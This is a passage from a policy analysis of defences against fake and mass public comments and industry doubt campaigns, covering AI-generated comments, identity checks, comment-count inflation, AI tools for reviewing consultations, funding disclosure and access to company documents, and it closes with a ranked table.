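An agency that only wants to know whether any comments are forged needs fewer replies. If a tenth of the comments are forged and forgery does not affect who replies, 29 replies give a 95 per cent chance that at least one person will deny writing the comment. Journalists have found forgeries this way. The committee's analysis cites a San Francisco Chronicle investigation of comments to the Bay Area's air district, in which a San Pablo resident said, "I never wrote the letter."

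The California legislature acted on weaker evidence than it might seem. The bill's author wrote that at least 20,000 AI-generated comments might have convinced the Southern California board, but the district had only the five replies and an internal review of language patterns and metadata as evidence.

### Identity checks

An agency can also require human verification before it accepts a comment, as the air district is considering for every submission. This makes public support harder to fake, however well the text reads, because a sponsor needs a real person for each comment. Verification would have stopped the net neutrality vendors only if it had required more than a name and address, since they had plenty of those.

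It would not have stopped Philip Morris, whose customers were real people and logged in. Simple puzzles such as reCAPTCHA, which a US advisory body recommended in 2021, are also weaker barriers now that AI agents can use a web browser.

Requiring a login burdens genuine participants. Kelly Hickler of the American Planning Association told Planning Magazine that online commenting opened public meetings to people with caring duties, shift work or disabilities. These people may be among the first to give up if commenting takes longer, and others will worry about a data leak. If a login had turned away one in ten of the 27,921 people whose responses the British government accepted, the government would have lost about 2,800 genuine views to keep out fakes that screening removed anyway.

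Hickler suggests asking for something small, such as a ZIP code. This would keep out a careless sender but not one with a mailing list. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes letting people comment anonymously once the agency has validated them, which would protect those who fear an employer or neighbor. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote California's law, thinks some effort is useful in itself because it shows officials that an issue matters to people. But how much effort people make also depends on how much free time they have.

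Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, whose side lost the vote in Southern California, fears a "race to the bottom" in which AI comments make all comments less credible and the safeguards then discourage people from taking part. Agencies could limit the damage by using strict checks only in consultations where screening or checking a sample of senders has found a problem.

### Comments are not votes

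Fake comments are worth buying only if officials or journalists count them. US agencies have no legal duty to count them. When BuzzFeed News asked about the vape flavor comments, the FDA replied that commenting "is not a vote" and that agencies decide on reasoning and scientific evidence. If officials work this way, a million copies of a weak argument should influence them no more than one copy, and nobody needs to establish who or what wrote it.

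Comment totals are also unreliable. Marcum and Haddad showed in July 2026 that anyone could inflate the count on regulations.gov, the US government's main website for comments. The form asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, and the site added any number up to 999,999 to the public total (Marcum and Haddad 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). Their test on a land management proposal raised the count from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, for which the site displayed 496,606 received and 164,654 posted.

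The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September 2026, and a few days later changed the label to make clear that the total includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals. An aircraft maintenance order from 2025 still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that someone had inflated that number, but they couldn't think of another explanation. In their random sample of 300 proposed rules, most totals matched the posted comments closely. Some large gaps have an innocent explanation, since the EPA posts only one representative letter for each mass campaign.

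Deleting one question from a form may be the cheapest effective defence found so far, and it had nothing to do with generated text. The number of comments also began to rise long before language models. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets, the files that agencies open for each rule. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 279,000 in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million in 2016–2025. Agencies had not opened more dockets. The rise came from a small number of dockets that attracted huge organized responses, which have become more common.

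Reading 1.52 million comments at a minute each would take about a dozen full-time staff a year. Marcum and Paine, two former federal officials who handled public comments, warn that when totals are high, officials can miss the few comments with information that could improve a rule.

In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, issued recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021), by one of the Conference's staff lawyers, describes its advice to use software that groups duplicate comments and to tell the public more directly which kinds of comment would help. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that the Conference also advised agencies to "welcome" identical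 comments as a single filing with many signatures. This would save organizers and officials work and show how much of the volume came from one source.

The Conference did not settle whether mass comments have any value. Some participants wanted to discourage them, arguing that rulemaking is not a popular vote. Others thought they could inform an agency about public values, or about how many people were likely to comply with a rule. Some also defended computer-generated comments, pointing out that a bot could find wrong citations and broken links in a proposal. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warned at the time against treating comments from the general public like fraudulent ones.

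As that warning points out, weighing comments by substance favours companies, which can easily pay for a detailed technical submission, over people without a lawyer or a scientist, who mainly have their numbers. An agency can find out what the public thinks more fairly with a random survey. At the price that the electric utilities' ICE campaign paid for its interviews in 1991, a survey of 1,000 people would cost about $100,000 today and have a margin of error of about 3 points. In Britain, polls showed that the campaign responses on plain cigarette packs differed greatly from public opinion.

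The approach works less well where officials face voters. Members of an elected council may have good political reasons to care about 20,000 angry emails that the law allows them to ignore.

The Conference is looking at the subject again. In April 2026 it advertised for consultants to study how agencies process comments, including with AI, and in October it asked the public for information. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) puts the consultants' budget at no more than $25,000, which is 0.6 per cent of what the broadband coalition spent on its campaign. A final vote would come in December 2027 or June 2028.

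### Sorting, searching and answering

Cheap text makes it harder to weigh comments by substance, because a sponsor can generate thousands of different arguments that each look as if they deserve a reply. Officials therefore need to read faster, and language models can help.

The British government has tested this on a real consultation. *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025), a press release from the UK technology department (DSIT), describes a tool called Consult, which processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool proposed themes for each of six questions, officials corrected the themes, and the tool then assigned responses to them. Officials also read every response for comparison.

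The tool's F1 score was 0.76 out of a possible 1. The score combines the share of the tool's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. If the two shares were equal, about a quarter of the tool's labels differed from the officials', and it missed about a quarter of theirs. Some of the difference must come from the officials, because people also disagree about themes. The ranking of themes hardly changed.

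The department estimates that such tools could save 75,000 days of work and £20 million a year across 500 consultations, or 150 days and £40,000 for each. Running the model costs very little. GPT-6.2 Astra could process all the Scottish responses for about $6 if they averaged 300 words. The savings estimate comes from one trial, in which nobody was trying to fool the tool. If the tool ranks themes by how often they appear, a flood of generated comments could push a theme to the top. Officials should also worry more about the rare comment that fits no theme, because it may contain the one new fact.

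American agencies are also trying AI. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. This speeds up the counting of votes but leaves the arguments unread. The law requires a reasoned decision, not a vote count, so an agency that relied on such totals could have trouble defending its rule in court.

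Researchers who study doubt campaigns could gain more from using models to search archives. At 250 words a page, Astra could read the 70 million pages of tobacco papers once for about $190,000, less than the price of five of Mobil's weekly advertorials. A person who spent a minute on each page would need nearly 600 years of full-time work. Researchers would also depend less on the companies' own index records. They would still have to open every document a model cited, in case the model had misread it.

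Claim checking has been measured better. In the largest persuasion experiments, researchers compared a model with professional fact-checkers, and the model did checking that would have taken people more than 23,000 hours at three minutes a claim. A health agency could use the same method to find false statements in large numbers of comments or letters before its experts read them.

Agencies can also use models to answer doubters, and facts were the most persuasive material in those experiments. An agency can do this openly, since it has no sponsor to hide, and can publish its sources so people can check them. But like a campaign, it has trouble getting people to read what it writes, and low-cost answers do little for people who never ask the question.

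### Declarations of who paid

Disclosure counters secrecy whether a person or a machine wrote the text. If the duty falls on organizers, it places no burden on ordinary commenters. The organizer of the Southern California campaign would have had to name the client, which he has declined to do, and anyone using a letter tool would learn who had paid for it before sending a letter.

Past experience with declarations is discouraging. Gilmore and colleagues report that companies get around journals' rules by sending money through third parties, that industry-funded authors often fail to declare the funding, and that editors find declarations hard to assess. Declaring the funding also does not remove the bias and may make matters worse.

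A useful disclosure rule would require the original source of the money, the amount and the name of whoever wrote the first draft, and would penalise false answers. Gilmore and colleagues propose a public database of authors' and editors' interests, so that a payment declared in one place would be visible everywhere. They also suggest taxing harmful industries to pay for research administered by an independent body. This scheme would affect the supply of scientists willing to lend their names more directly than any declaration, because they would have another source of funding. It needs legislation and far more money than the other measures, so it is a poor candidate for a first grant.

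### Rules for letters to journals

Letters are the easiest way into a medical journal, and the surge in letters since 2023 came from authors with no record of writing any. Limiting how many letters each author can publish in a journal would achieve little, because one physician who published 84 letters in 2025 could have sent two to each of 42 journals. Editors would have to share records or look authors up in the public indexes that researchers used to find the pattern. The researchers needed only names and dates, so the check works however well a letter is written.

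Editors can also check references cheaply. The letter that started the investigation cited papers for claims that did not appear in them. Astra could read five cited papers of 8,000 words each for about 43 cents and list any that did not support the letter. An editor could then confirm the list.

Neither rule would have caught Nathan Mantel, the Tobacco Institute's paid letter writer, who had real credentials and arguments and a modest output. Sponsors will still want such people, so requiring writers to declare funding and authorship matters more here than limiting numbers. Limits would also burden specialists who legitimately respond to many papers in their field, though editors could easily make exceptions.

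### Access to company documents

The tobacco companies' internal papers revealed what disclosure rules had not, because they weren't written for the public. Gilmore and colleagues describe how Britain relied on voluntary agreements for decades after doctors first reported on smoking and health in 1962. The first agreement, in 1972, put advice such as "leave a long stub" on cigarette packs. A 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company later showed that the industry knew such agreements did not work, but valued them because they kept regulation away and improved its standing with governments.

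Researchers published the first studies of the documents in 1995. Negotiations for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty began the following year. Gilmore and colleagues credit the documents with helping to start the negotiations and with the article that obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry. Stricter rules also had other causes. Britain had already made health warnings compulsory in 1991, under a European directive.

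Access to documents makes it harder for campaigns to stay secret, works however good the generated text is, and puts no burden on people who comment or write letters. It may work better against campaigns that use language models, because instructions to a model are written down and its provider may keep a log of them.

The main drawback of relying on internal company documents is how long they take to come out. The tobacco papers became public some forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting, and only because states and smokers sued. Funders can shorten the wait by supporting freedom of information appeals and legal help for whistleblowers. Public prosecutors can ask for the release of documents whenever they settle with a company, which costs the public little. The archives that hold these documents also need money, particularly for industries that courts have examined less thoroughly than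 tobacco.

### A ranking

The order below is for a funder concerned with doubt campaigns. An agency about to open a consultation should instead start with screening and an honest comment count, because both work immediately. Company documents come first because the evidence that they changed policy is strongest. Declarations come third because a false one is safe for the sponsor unless documents can contradict it.

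| Rank | Defence | Scarce input it acts on | Works on unrecognizable text? | Cost to genuine participants | Assumption behind the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to company documents | Secrecy | Yes | Almost none | Courts keep ordering disclosure, and companies keep records |
| 2 | Weighing comments by substance | Apparent public support | Yes, if officials can keep up with the reading | Groups that rely on numbers lose influence | Officials really do ignore the totals |
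| 3 | Declaring who paid and who wrote | Secrecy, scientific names | Yes | Small, if the duty falls on organizers | Someone checks, and false declarations bring a penalty |
| 4 | Technical screening | Apparent public support | Yes | Some real people wrongly excluded | Senders keep using crude automation |
| 5 | Journal rules on letters | Scientific names | Yes | Small | Editors share records, and letters influence decisions |
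| 6 | Identity checks | Apparent public support | Yes | High for people with little time or reason to fear exposure | Invented or stolen identities are a bigger problem than recruited customers |
| 7 | Detectors of AI text | None | No | False accusations | Senders do not edit the text or change models |
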